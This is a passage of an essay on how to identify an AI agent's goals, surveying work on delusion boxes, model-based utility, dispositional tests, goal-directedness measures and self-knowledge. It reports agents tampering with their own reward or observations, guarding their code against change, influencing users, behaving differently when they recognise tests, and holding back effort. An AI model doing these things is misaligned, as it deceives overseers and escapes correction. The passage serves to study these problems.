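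The reinforcement-learning agent isn't certain at first that the box exists. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it can get without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P, since the reward is 1 if the box works. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, assuming a perfect reward when there is no box. So the agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If r is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.67, and if r is 0.9, it is about 0.91. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration has already raised P high enough.

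The goal-seeking agent can need much less evidence, because each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose it could fake success in two steps but would need ten to achieve it. Then the box is worth using if P × 2⁻² is greater than 2⁻¹⁰, which means P is above 1/256.

The knowledge-seeking agent is different because it seeks observations it couldn't have predicted. It learns very little from a program it wrote and sent to the box, and that program blocks information about the more complicated environment behind the box. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect the version that has to learn to behave similarly.

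The other three agents are still pursuing their coded objectives when they use the box. Their code counts rewards, observations or correct predictions, and the box provides them, so the gap is between the designer's intention and the code, as it was with the racing boat. The reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite its reward and still receive accurate information about everything else, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their view of the world.

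A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can still be very active. Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can change the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best policy for maximizing reward is then the same as that of an agent whose only task is to keep its code intact. Once the box supplies the maximum reward, only a change to the program that operates the box can reduce that reward. An observer who saw the agent guarding its code might never guess that its objective was to maximize reward.

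### Utility over a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes that an agent first learn a model of its environment and then compute its utility from the model instead of from its observations. He uses his dogs as an example. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about their well-being rather than about seeing them. Watching a film doesn't mislead him, because he uses it to update his model of a make-believe world, not his model of the real one.

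In his formal version, h is the history of the agent's actions and observations, q is the most probable model given h, and z is a possible history of the model's internal states. The utility of h is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

summed over every z. The agent thus averages over what may really have happened, given everything it has done and seen. The history has to include its actions, because otherwise the agent couldn't take into account that it had tampered with its own observations.

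In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent can observe a switch that is either on or off. Every fourth step, the environment resets it at random, and in between it stays as it is. The agent gets 1 point whenever it correctly guesses the next position. If it watches the switch, it is right three times out of four for certain and has an even chance the fourth time, so it averages

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

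The agent can also replace its observations with any values, but it doesn't, because it would then lose track of the switch and its long-run average would fall to 0.5. It learned about the tampering along with everything else, so its model predicts that a false reading would not move the switch.

The blue robot whose cells kept their colour in the dark avoided the shutter for a similar reason. Its objective doesn't reward it for knowing where the balls are, but closing the shutter wouldn't remove any balls from its model. Hibbard's own explanation is that an agent has to keep observing to estimate the state of the environment accurately. He notes that this reason no longer applies in a deterministic environment once the agent has learned an accurate model. He argues from two examples and doesn't prove that any broad class of agents will avoid deluding themselves.

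*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) is a reply of sorts to him. It argues that an agent whose utility is based on the state of the world may still tamper with its inputs, since some utility functions directly endorse self-delusion. For instance, a robot's model may include its own camera, and its objective may count the blue pixels in that camera. The count is a fact about the world, just as the colour of a ball is, and closing the shutter changes it.

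Hibbard's proposal also requires the designer to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The designer therefore has to describe things in words, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and the program has to find something in the learned model that fits the description. Hibbard assumes that an algorithm for this exists, without discussing how it would work. If nothing in the model fits, the agent may fail or keep learning to try to find a match. He expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work there, but accepts that his approach will not work in arbitrary environments.

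The match may also change as the model improves, which brings back de Blanc's problem. Hibbard proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent won't choose to rewrite its utility function, because it judges every rewrite by the function it already has. But if the definition calls for a new match whenever the model improves, the agent may rate the resulting utility function below its current one. In his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition, and treats Armstrong's motivated value selection as one case of it.

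Researchers have since worked on the matching problem that Hibbard set aside. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses a simulated world of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid, and no single cell or rule represents it. Finding gliders in a model that describes only cells is a stand-in for finding a strawberry in a model of quantum fields.

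For the blue robot, the program would have to find blue objects in a model of light, surfaces and cameras. It could test candidates against labelled examples, but if the camera worked in every example, the paint on a ball and the pixels in the camera image would both fit the labels. Telling them apart would require an example with a blue ball behind a closed shutter, labelled by someone who knew the ball was there.

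## Finding an agent's goal by varying its situation

One can find out an agent's goal by changing its situation, for example by adding a knight to a chessboard, making a wall permeable or jerking the agent's arm onto a different lever. This method rests on the dispositional account of goals, according to which a system pursues an outcome G to the extent that its behaviour would change to bring about G if circumstances changed.

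Let C be a set of circumstances. For each circumstance c in C, let a(c) be the action the system would take, and let B(c) be the set of actions that would bring about the goal G or make it as likely as possible. The system pursues G across C to the extent that a(c) belongs to B(c). The circumstances must differ enough that no single action belongs to B(c) in all of them. Otherwise, a system that can do only one thing could appear to pursue G. For example, an agent that always runs right appears to pursue coins when every coin is on the right.

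The account doesn't specify which circumstances to include, or how to score a system that succeeds in only some of them. Researchers have made different choices on both points.

### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit is an agent in this sense, because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper points out that a rock that happens to block a pipe wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, even though it stops the water as well as a plug would.

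Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability p and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is in the right square with probability q and otherwise in the left one. If p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left |
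|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants the cheese and knows both p and q chooses right in the top and bottom rows and left in the other two. When p is 0.25 and q is 0.9, it sets off away from where the cheese probably is, because it expects to slip. A mouse that just likes going right chooses right in every row.

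A further experiment tests whether the mouse wants to be in a particular square for its own sake or only to get the cheese. Suppose the experimenters start handing out cheese at random, wherever the mouse is standing, and the mouse learns of this. If it only wanted cheese, it stops adapting to the ice, because its position no longer affects whether it gets any, but if it wanted to be in the right square for its own sake, it goes on adapting. Kenton and colleagues turn this test into an algorithm and prove that it correctly identifies every decision and every objective under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally.

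Under this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would go on switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. The paper classifies most policies trained by reinforcement learning the same way, since they stay fixed after training.

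By this standard, the CoinRun runner is probably not an agent, but the runner together with its training process is. The larger system pursues coins, since training with moved coins produced runners that went for them. The runner still has dispositions. It jumps over obstacles in levels it has never seen, because they appear on the screen, but it can't learn that a button has started to do something else. The dispositional account covers both kinds of change, so the runner can have an effective goal whether or not we call it an agent.

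The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. In a simple system with an actor and a critic, the algorithm finds two agents. The critic's goal is to predict the reward correctly, and the actor's goal is to follow the critic's advice. If the model leaves out the critic, the algorithm finds a single agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate. If a model omits the variable that an agent is actually optimising, the algorithm labels that variable's causes as the objective instead.

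Kenton and colleagues give an example of how a coded objective can mislead a reader. Designers might worry that a recommendation system will push users towards extreme opinions to make their clicks easier to predict. To prevent this, they have the system maximize the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions. The objective doesn't mention how opinions change. But if the designers fitted the model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would alter the data, which would alter the predictions and, in turn, the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues argue that the system is then influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

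### A score in bits

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Following Dennett, they measure how well we can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a utility function U. They call this measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG).

The assumption has to allow for agents of any skill. For each level of expected utility the agent could reach, MEG therefore uses the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, these policies have the form

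π_β(a) = e^(β × EU(a)) / Σ e^(β × EU(b))

where EU(a) is the expected utility of action a and the sum runs over all available actions b. With β at 0 the policy is random, with a large β it nearly always takes the best action, and with a negative β it favours bad ones. If the agent has n actions and really follows the policy π, its score is

MEG(π) = max over β of Σ π(a) × [log₂ π_β(a) − log₂(1/n)]

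This is how many bits better the best of these models predicts the agent than a blind guess does.

A blind guess between two actions has a base-2 log-probability of −1. If the agent takes the better action 80% of the time, the best model also predicts 80%, and the score is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 1 ≈ 0.28.

| How often the agent takes the better action | MEG in bits | MEG with a sign |
|---|---|---|
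| Always | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| Never | 1 | −1 |

Because β can be negative, an agent that always picks the worse action scores as high as one that always picks the better one. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that the score is meant to show how unlikely the agent's results are to be an accident. They also suggest making the score negative if the agent gets less expected utility than a random policy would, and the last column shows the scores with this change. The delivery robot with the reversed comparison would then score below zero.

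The sign can mislead because it depends on whose beliefs go into the expected utilities. The lever agent with the dogmatic prior always pulls a lever worth 0.2 when the other is worth 0.9. It scores −1 under the real payoffs, as if it hated reward, but 1 under its own beliefs. Choices alone don't separate beliefs from utilities, so the modeller has to decide whose beliefs to use before calculating the score.

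The score also depends on the situations in which it is measured. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, a coin is always at the right-hand end, and the agent always goes right. It scores 1 bit for pursuing the coin and 1 bit for pursuing the right-hand end. If the coin is instead equally likely to be at either end and the agent still always goes right, a model that predicts coin-seeking is wrong half the time. The best β is then 0, so the score for the coin falls to 0, while the score for the right-hand end stays at 1. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those Kenton and colleagues use might distinguish true goals from ones that fit only a particular set of situations.

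When the agent's goal is unknown, MEG takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. This brings back the bottle cap problem, because any agent that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. The modeller avoids this by considering only utilities over things other than the agent's behaviour, such as its position.

MEG alone can't distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can influence a later outcome only through an earlier one, its MEG score for the earlier outcome is at least as high as for the later one. A mouse that reaches cheese in order to eat it will therefore score at least as high for reaching the cheese as for eating it. Breaking the link between reaching and eating, as in the experiment with cheese handed out at random, would distinguish the two goals.

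The researchers tried their measure on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in one top corner and has to reach the other without stepping onto the cliff between them, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. They varied how often the agent made random moves and, separately, how long a stretch of squares counted as the goal. These are some of the scores, in natural units, where one bit is about 0.69:

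| Policy | Score for the coded reward | Score for the best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy, goal of length 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Best policy, goal of length 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Best policy, goal of length 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Best policy, goal of length 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50% random moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random moves | 0.008 | 0.09 |

As the goal is lengthened to cover more squares, it becomes easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The score for the coded reward drops by about half as a result, though not steadily. The score for the best-fitting goal stays high because the best policy keeps heading for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the coded reward does. An agent that does exactly what its coded objective calls for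 can therefore look as if it has a narrower goal. One could test whether its goal really is narrower by blocking the nearest squares and seeing whether it goes to the others.

The fall from 37.8 to 2.4 with only 10% random moves is surprisingly steep. A likely reason is that in MEG's models, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas these agents moved at random as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, the score depends on the kind of mistakes an agent makes as well as the number.

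### Agents, devices and random rewards

An earlier measure lets two kinds of explanation compete. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, call a system a device if we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it optimizes. They start from even odds, so the probability that a system is an agent is

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

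where each M is the average probability that explanations of one kind give to the observed behaviour.

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device explanation, the triangle's next move depended only on its last move and on what was in front of it. Under the agent explanation, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, usually by a shortest route. The numbers below are negative log-probabilities, so the explanation with the lower number is the better one.

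| Path | Device | Agent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

The change of balloon counts as an agent's behaviour only because Orseau and colleagues used a version of the agent explanation that lets the goal change occasionally. With a single fixed goal, the agent explanation's number would have been 92.1, and the device explanation would have scored better. Likewise, the four goals they considered didn't include avoiding walls, which might be described as the goal of the triangle that follows the walls.

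Kenton and colleagues object that this method looks only at what a system actually does, so it could classify a rock of the right size as an agent. They add that if a system makes only one yes-or-no decision, describing its goal can't be shorter than describing the decision. The two definitions also classify the network that suggests moves in the Go program AlphaGo differently. Orseau and colleagues say there is a strong case for describing the network as an agent, even without search, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a frozen network generally isn't an agent, since it wouldn't adapt if the rules of Go changed.

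Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, don't look for a particular goal. They ask whether a policy is of the kind that pursuing some goal tends to produce:

G(π) = P(π | best policy for a random reward) / P(π | random policy)

In an invented example, a robot in a house with two rooms can stay or change rooms at each step, and it gets a random reward for being in each room. One room will have the higher reward, and the best policy is to go there and stay. "Stay in the kitchen and leave the hall" is therefore best half the time, and "stay in the hall and leave the kitchen" is best the other half. Each has a one in four chance of being picked at random, so its ratio is 1/2 divided by 1/4, or 2. "Always stay" and "always move" are never best, so their ratio is 0. If the robot could also be rewarded for the act of staying, "always stay" would sometimes be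 best.

Nobody can calculate this ratio exactly in a large environment, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate the probability that a policy was computed from a reward. If that probability is 0.8, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In 10,000 small random environments, the best clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which policies computed from a reward did less often.

They also tested the idea on the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies on every token (a word or piece of a word) of answers to maths problems, and others on only one or ten random tokens per answer, to imitate a reward that comes rarely. A classifier given only the models' internal activity ranked the copies in the right order, even on a second set of problems. This is evidence that the style of training detectably affects a model's internal activity, but it doesn't show that any of the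 models pursued a goal.

### Objections from an empty grid

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness scores measure an objective property of a system. They think a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard first ask about goals that are out of reach. In a grid without any cheese, nothing the mouse does brings cheese closer, so a determined search and aimless wandering both get a MEG of 0. They point out that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so every behaviour counts as equally directed at cheese. But MacDermott and colleagues present MEG as a measure of evidence, and say that a lack of evidence doesn't imply the lack of a goal. On the dispositional account, we get evidence by putting some cheese in the grid.

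In a harder example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether this mouse is goal-directed depends on how we formalize the choice. But its score for reaching the black hole is 0 however we formalize it, because every policy brings the same utility, which leaves only the random model to compare the mouse with. The formalization starts to matter when we allow goals about the route the mouse takes.

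Their objection about granularity is more serious. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, to eat now or to keep for later, or it may only want to stop being hungry. If two of these goals call for different behaviour in some situation, an experimenter can set up that situation, for instance by swapping the cheese for another piece. But one can always add another condition to a goal, so any finite set of tests leaves some versions undecided. Tests can show that an agent has one goal rather than a specific rival, as they did with the coin and the end of the level, but they can't rule out a finer description that fits better.

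Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the models are too simple for settings with several agents. MEG treats everything outside the agent as random. If two mice race for the cheese and one turns away from it, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods exist for analysing such games, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

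Researchers tested whether they could identify a network's goal by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this to show that very different weights can serve the same goal, but grant that a better classifier might have succeeded.

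They accept the measures as practical tools if researchers are open about the assumptions, but would rather watch agents in realistic simulations. Someone still has to choose which situations to simulate, so this is another way of varying an agent's circumstances. The observer's choices don't make the answers subjective. Whether the runner would pass a coin on its left is a fact about the runner, even though the observer decided to ask about coins.

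Rajcic and Søgaard think a method that Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed for language models in 2025 could deal with some goals that are out of reach. The method separates what a model can do from how willing it is to do it. Everitt's team first estimates a model's capabilities in controlled settings, then calculates the best behaviour possible with those capabilities and compares it with what the model does.

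For example, suppose two models each have to find the cheapest of four flights, and both succeed half the time. In separate tests, the first looks up and compares prices perfectly, so it could always succeed. The second misreads prices so often that 50% is the best it could do. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. We could score each model by how much of its possible gain over guessing it achieves:

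- first model: (0.5 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.33
- second model: (0.5 − 0.25) / (0.5 − 0.25) = 1

The second model is doing all it can, while the first is holding something back or stopping early. The calculation assumes that both models tried their best in the separate tests. If a model also made little effort in those tests, the calculation would underestimate its ability and so overestimate its willingness.

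### Which changes count

If the mouse doesn't know the cheese has moved, it will run to the old place even if cheese is all it wants. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes an agent learns about before it settles on a policy from changes it doesn't. Failure to adapt is evidence that an agent lacks a goal only if the agent had the relevant information in a form it could use. A person can be told about a change, but a mouse needs repeated trials to learn about it. The lever agent gets the information only by pulling the lever it avoids, and a frozen network may have no way to receive it.

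A fair test can change an agent's beliefs as well as its surroundings. It can also give the agent more time, if the agent would use it to plan further ahead. Repairing the agent's code is different, because the repaired agent may have dispositions that the original lacked.

The thermostat example suggests that a repair to one system can be an ordinary event inside a larger one. The delivery robot with the reversed comparison would seek out the pond in any weather, but a programmer who checked its deliveries would notice the wet parcels and correct the code. The robot pursues low utility, and the robot and programmer together pursue dry parcels. These claims don't conflict, since they are about different systems. But if the programmer has left and nobody checks the parcels, the larger system no longer exists, and nothing there is disposed to keep them dry.

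### Masks and finks

A test may not reveal a real disposition. A safety filter could mask the robot's goal, as packing masks a glass's fragility. If the filter cancelled every command to drive into water, the robot might deliver dry parcels for years while its planner kept choosing to drive into the pond. A tester could discover this by removing the filter without changing the robot itself.

Other dispositions, which philosophers call finkish, vanish or appear because of the test. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device, an "electro-fink", that makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, so the simple analysis of dispositions wrongly implies that the wire is live all along. A reversed device makes a live wire go dead at the moment of contact.

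Agents that learn can have finkish dispositions, which disappear when tested. Suppose a tester moves the coins in CoinRun but leaves training switched on. Over enough levels, training replaces the agent's disposition to run to the end of the level with one to go for the coins, and the tester may wrongly conclude that it wanted the coins from the start. Teaching an agent about a change through repeated trials carries the same risk, since the trials may give it a new goal along with the new information.

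If an agent recognizes tests and behaves differently in them, but nothing inside it changes, it has one disposition for tests and another for the rest of the time, so it isn't finkish. A tester who uses only tests the agent recognizes will measure only the first disposition.

David Lewis's remedy for finks was, roughly, to ask what a thing would do if it kept its present internal properties for long enough to respond. This is easy with software, because an engineer can copy an agent, prevent the copy from changing itself and test it. But this would also prevent the lever agent from learning that the other lever is safe, which is how it would show that it wants reward. The engineer needs to let its beliefs change while keeping its goal fixed, and she can do this because its prior and objective are in separate parts of the program. The CoinRun runner has no such division, so she has to freeze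 all of it or none.

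## Whether an agent that reads its own objective knows its goal

A tester has to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, but an agent that can read its own source code seems to have a more direct way to find out. Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* shows how badly an agent without that access could misjudge its goal. In one version of the story, a robot that shoots blue things has human-level intelligence but cannot read its program, so it can learn about itself only by watching its own actions. It might conclude that it is on a quest to rid the world of blue. When someone fits it with a lens that inverts colours, it notices that it is shooting yellow things and is ashamed of having strayed from its quest. If it had read its program, it would have found a colour threshold and a firing routine, but no goal of eliminating blue.

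Reading is less decisive when the program does contain an objective.

### From a line of code to a goal

Suppose the delivery robot from the first section reads its program, finds the function U, and concludes "My goal is U". The code supports only the narrower claim that the expression U is stored where the program keeps its objective. To conclude anything about its effective goal, the robot needs more premises, each of which fails for some agent in the earlier sections.

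| Further premise | An agent for which it fails |
|---|---|
| The running program uses U as something to raise | The delivery robot with the reversed comparison |
| The planner looks far enough ahead | The coin planner with a two-step limit |
| The learned parts steer towards U | The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin |
| The agent's beliefs about its options are roughly right | The lever agent that fears a hell world |
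| The terms in U refer to what the agent takes them to refer to | The robot that closes the shutter on its own camera |
| Nothing else in the program amounts to a goal of its own | A chess program that gets its queen out by any route open to it |

The conclusion can still be true when a premise fails. For example, the lever agent does want reward, although its behaviour looks like obedience. But the robot can't tell from U alone whether any premise fails in its own case, or what follows if one does.

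Even if all the premises are true, the robot may not know its conclusion. Many philosophers think that knowledge requires safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. In *Are We Luminous?*, Srinivasan (2013) describes someone who looks out of a window and believes that it is raining. It is, but a prankster has put up a screen outside that shows an image of rain. She doesn't know that it is raining, because she would have believed it even if the rain had just stopped.

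The robot can be in a similar position. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 robots with the same U, but 200 of them get the planner with the reversed comparison. One of the other 800 reads U and correctly concludes that its goal is U. Any of the 200 would have drawn the same conclusion from the same text and been wrong.

The robot can fix this kind of ignorance by also reading its planner. It then relies on a method that would have exposed the reversed comparison, so its belief no longer depends on which planner it happened to get. Nobody has an exact rule for which cases are similar enough to matter. Srinivasan, following the philosopher Timothy Williamson, accepts that our judgements about similarity depend partly on our judgements about who knows what.

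### Proving what a program does

A robot could try to establish the other premises by reading the rest of its program. C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of program verification, claimed that all the consequences of running a program can in principle be deduced from its text. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) quotes this claim in its account of the controversy that followed.

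A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 puts one limit on the idea. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given property, such as always returning the action with the highest U, unless all programs have that property or none do.

To see why, suppose such an algorithm existed for the property of always returning the best action. Let M be a planner with this property and Q any other program. Consider a third program that runs Q, discards the result, and then runs M. If Q stops, the third program returns what M returns, so it has the property. If Q runs forever, the third program never returns anything, so it lacks the property. Applying the algorithm to the third program would therefore determine whether Q stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

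Despite the theorem, it is still possible to prove things about a particular planner. Suppose a planner stores the first action on its list, then goes through the rest and replaces the stored action whenever it finds one with a higher score. After one action, the stored action is the best so far. If that is true after k actions, the next comparison makes it true after k + 1. So at the end of the list, the planner has stored the best action. If the comparison is reversed, the same proof shows that the planner has stored the worst action, so the misdirected robot could prove that it works against U.

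The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and a designer can stick to programs that are easy to check. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a machine with finite memory, since one could in principle examine every state it can be in. This is little help in practice, because even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10^301 possible states.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* divides the methods for checking software into formal verification and testing. Some formal methods derive the desired behaviour from axioms that describe the program, and others search a model of all its possible states. Testers run the program on some of its inputs and watch what happens. As Edsger Dijkstra pointed out, this can reveal bugs but can't show that there are none.

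A formal proof shows that a program meets a specification, which someone has to choose. If the robot proves that its planner always picks the action with the highest expected U according to its world model, it has ruled out the reversed comparison. But the lever agent and the robot that closes its shutter would pass the same check, because both choose perfectly by their own models. A specification that excluded them would have to describe the world as well as the program.

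Fetzer (1988) raised a different objection in *Program Verification*. He argued that we can prove things about algorithms because they are logical structures, but programs are causal models of those structures, so no proof can guarantee how a physical machine will perform. For example, the robot's eight-bit scores can overflow even if a proof that treats them as ordinary whole numbers is flawless.

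The article provoked angry letters. One, in *Editorial Process Verification*, complained that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Barwise reports that Bevier, Smith and Young replied that one can analyse a computer down to its logic gates. At that level, they argued, a physical gate differs so little from its mathematical counterpart that the difference can be ignored, and anyone who refuses to ignore it would have to give up physics too. Barwise thinks both sides had a point. A proof is about a mathematical model, and forgetting that the model isn't the machine is what he calls the Fallacy of Identification. But he considers the models of computers better than most models in applied mathematics, since people built the machines and understand them well.

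Fetzer is right that the robot can't be certain of its goal by deduction alone, but knowledge may not require such certainty. If processors like the robot's almost never fail, its belief that the machine follows the code could not easily have been false, which is all that the safety condition on knowledge requires.

A robot that checks itself also lacks an independent check. Barwise recalls an earlier attack on verification by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who argued that mathematicians trust proofs because other mathematicians examine them, while hardly anyone reads a proof about a program. If the robot runs its proof checker on the same processor as its planner, one fault could corrupt both, so it would be better to run the checker on a second machine.

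### Planners that err on 1%, 2% and 3% of their choices

Even if the robot checked everything that can be checked, it would still be ignorant of some things about itself, according to Williamson's argument in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). He calls a condition luminous if whoever is in it is in a position to know that they are in it. He argues that almost no condition is luminous, although people have often thought that pain, feeling cold and wanting something are.

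His example is a woman who feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold. Divide the morning into milliseconds. The argument uses these premises:

- *Luminosity:* if she feels cold at one moment, she knows at that moment that she feels cold.
- *Margin for error:* if she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.
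- She feels cold at dawn and doesn't feel cold at noon.

She feels cold at dawn, so luminosity implies that she knows it. The margin for error then implies that she still feels cold a millisecond later, so she knows it then too, and so on until noon. But she doesn't feel cold at noon. Williamson resolves the contradiction by giving up luminosity. He keeps the margin for error, which he bases on safety, because she can barely tell one moment from the next. If she had stopped feeling cold a millisecond later, she could easily have gone on believing that she felt cold.

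*Comment on Action and Luminosity* (Blog of the APA, 2018) discusses a similar argument about action, based on cases that shade gradually from doing something into not doing it. We can construct similar cases for pursuing an objective, using 101 agents, numbered 0 to 100, that all have the same U and always choose between two actions. Agent 0 always picks the action with the higher expected U. Agent 1 picks the lower one on 1% of its choices, agent 2 on 2%, and so on up to agent 100, which always picks the lower one and is as misdirected as the delivery robot.

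Agent 0 pursues U and agent 100 doesn't. For now, we count an agent as pursuing U if it errs on fewer than half its choices. Each agent examines its last 400 choices and concludes that it pursues U if fewer than 200 were errors.

| Agent | Pursues U? | Chance that it concludes it does |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Yes | almost 100% |
| 45 | Yes | about 97% |
| 49 | Yes | about 64% |
| 50 | No | about 48% |

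If agent 49 concludes that it pursues U, it is right. But agent 50, which is almost identical, would wrongly conclude the same thing nearly half the time, so agent 49's belief isn't safe and doesn't count as knowledge. Srinivasan also notes that a sharp boundary doesn't remove this problem, and the boundary here is sharp. The argument still allows an agent to know its goal in clear cases. Agent 30, for example, doesn't have this problem, because all the agents like it pursue U too.

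### Whether exact access to the error rate helps

Several philosophers reject Williamson's margin for error. In *Luminous Margins*, Weatherson (2004) argues that Williamson uses the wrong form of the safety rule, and that the right one might not conflict with luminosity. In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker (2008) points out that safety forbids *believing* something false in a similar case. If the woman stops believing that she feels cold the moment she stops feeling cold, she never has a false belief, and her true beliefs may all be safe. To exclude this, Williamson has to assume that even after careful reflection, someone can feel cold without believing it, or believe it without feeling cold. Defenders of luminosity deny this assumption.

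Srinivasan replies that a belief can fail to be knowledge because of a near-belief. She imagines Henrietta, who watches a glass drain and believes that it is at least half empty exactly when it is. Henrietta counts as believing something once she is 80% confident of it. Just before the water reaches the halfway mark, she is 79% confident that the glass is at least half empty, which is false, and she might already act on it. Srinivasan concludes that when the water reaches the mark, Henrietta doesn't yet know that the glass is half empty. This conclusion could be avoided only if her confidence jumped at that point, say from 0% to 80%. Srinivasan thinks people's confidence doesn't jump like that, because we tend to believe similar things in similar situations.

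Suppose each of the 101 agents can read its exact error rate as a number in its code. A program that compares 49 with 50 can move from full confidence to none in a single step. If the boundary is at 50 and the agent knows this, agent 49 can know that it pursues U. Srinivasan's version of the argument gives no reason to doubt this, because she says it is about creatures like us and that other possible creatures could be luminous.

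Berker's own reply is less useful for these agents. Feeling cold and believing that one feels cold are plausibly closely connected, but an agent's planner and its self-description are usually separate parts of the program, and an engineer can edit either without the other. However, De Rizzo (2025) argues in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* that Williamson's argument doesn't straightforwardly extend to belief. So an agent might always be able to know that it *believes* its goal is U, even if it can't always know that its goal is U.

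However, the boundary at 50 was arbitrary, since the ordinary meaning of "pursues U" gives no reason to put it there rather than at 40 or 30. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness doesn't help place the boundary, because it falls smoothly as the error rate rises and reaches 0 only at agent 50.

Agent 37 knows that it errs on 37% of its choices, but it may still not know whether it pursues U. On Williamson's theory of vagueness, "pursues U" has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. Agent 37 then knows its exact error rate but not whether the phrase applies to an agent with that rate. Many other philosophers think there is no fact about whether borderline agents pursue U, and in that case there is no such fact for agent 37 to be ignorant of.

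This second view still leaves a dispute about the last clear case. Srinivasan discusses Jonathan Vogel's example of an umpire who is right about every clear pitch but occasionally makes a definite call on one that is too close to call. Vogel thinks the umpire knows in all the clear cases. Srinivasan thinks the umpire doesn't know in some of them, because some of his calls on nearby pitches aren't true, even if they aren't false either.

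It hardly matters in practice who is right. "I choose the worse action 37% of the time" is more informative than "I pursue U", and an agent that knows the first has little reason to worry about the second. The error rate is also easier to learn than the probability that a learned network misjudges a ring of stones, or whether the robot's prior is sensible, since no single line of code shows either of these.

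### When reading may be enough

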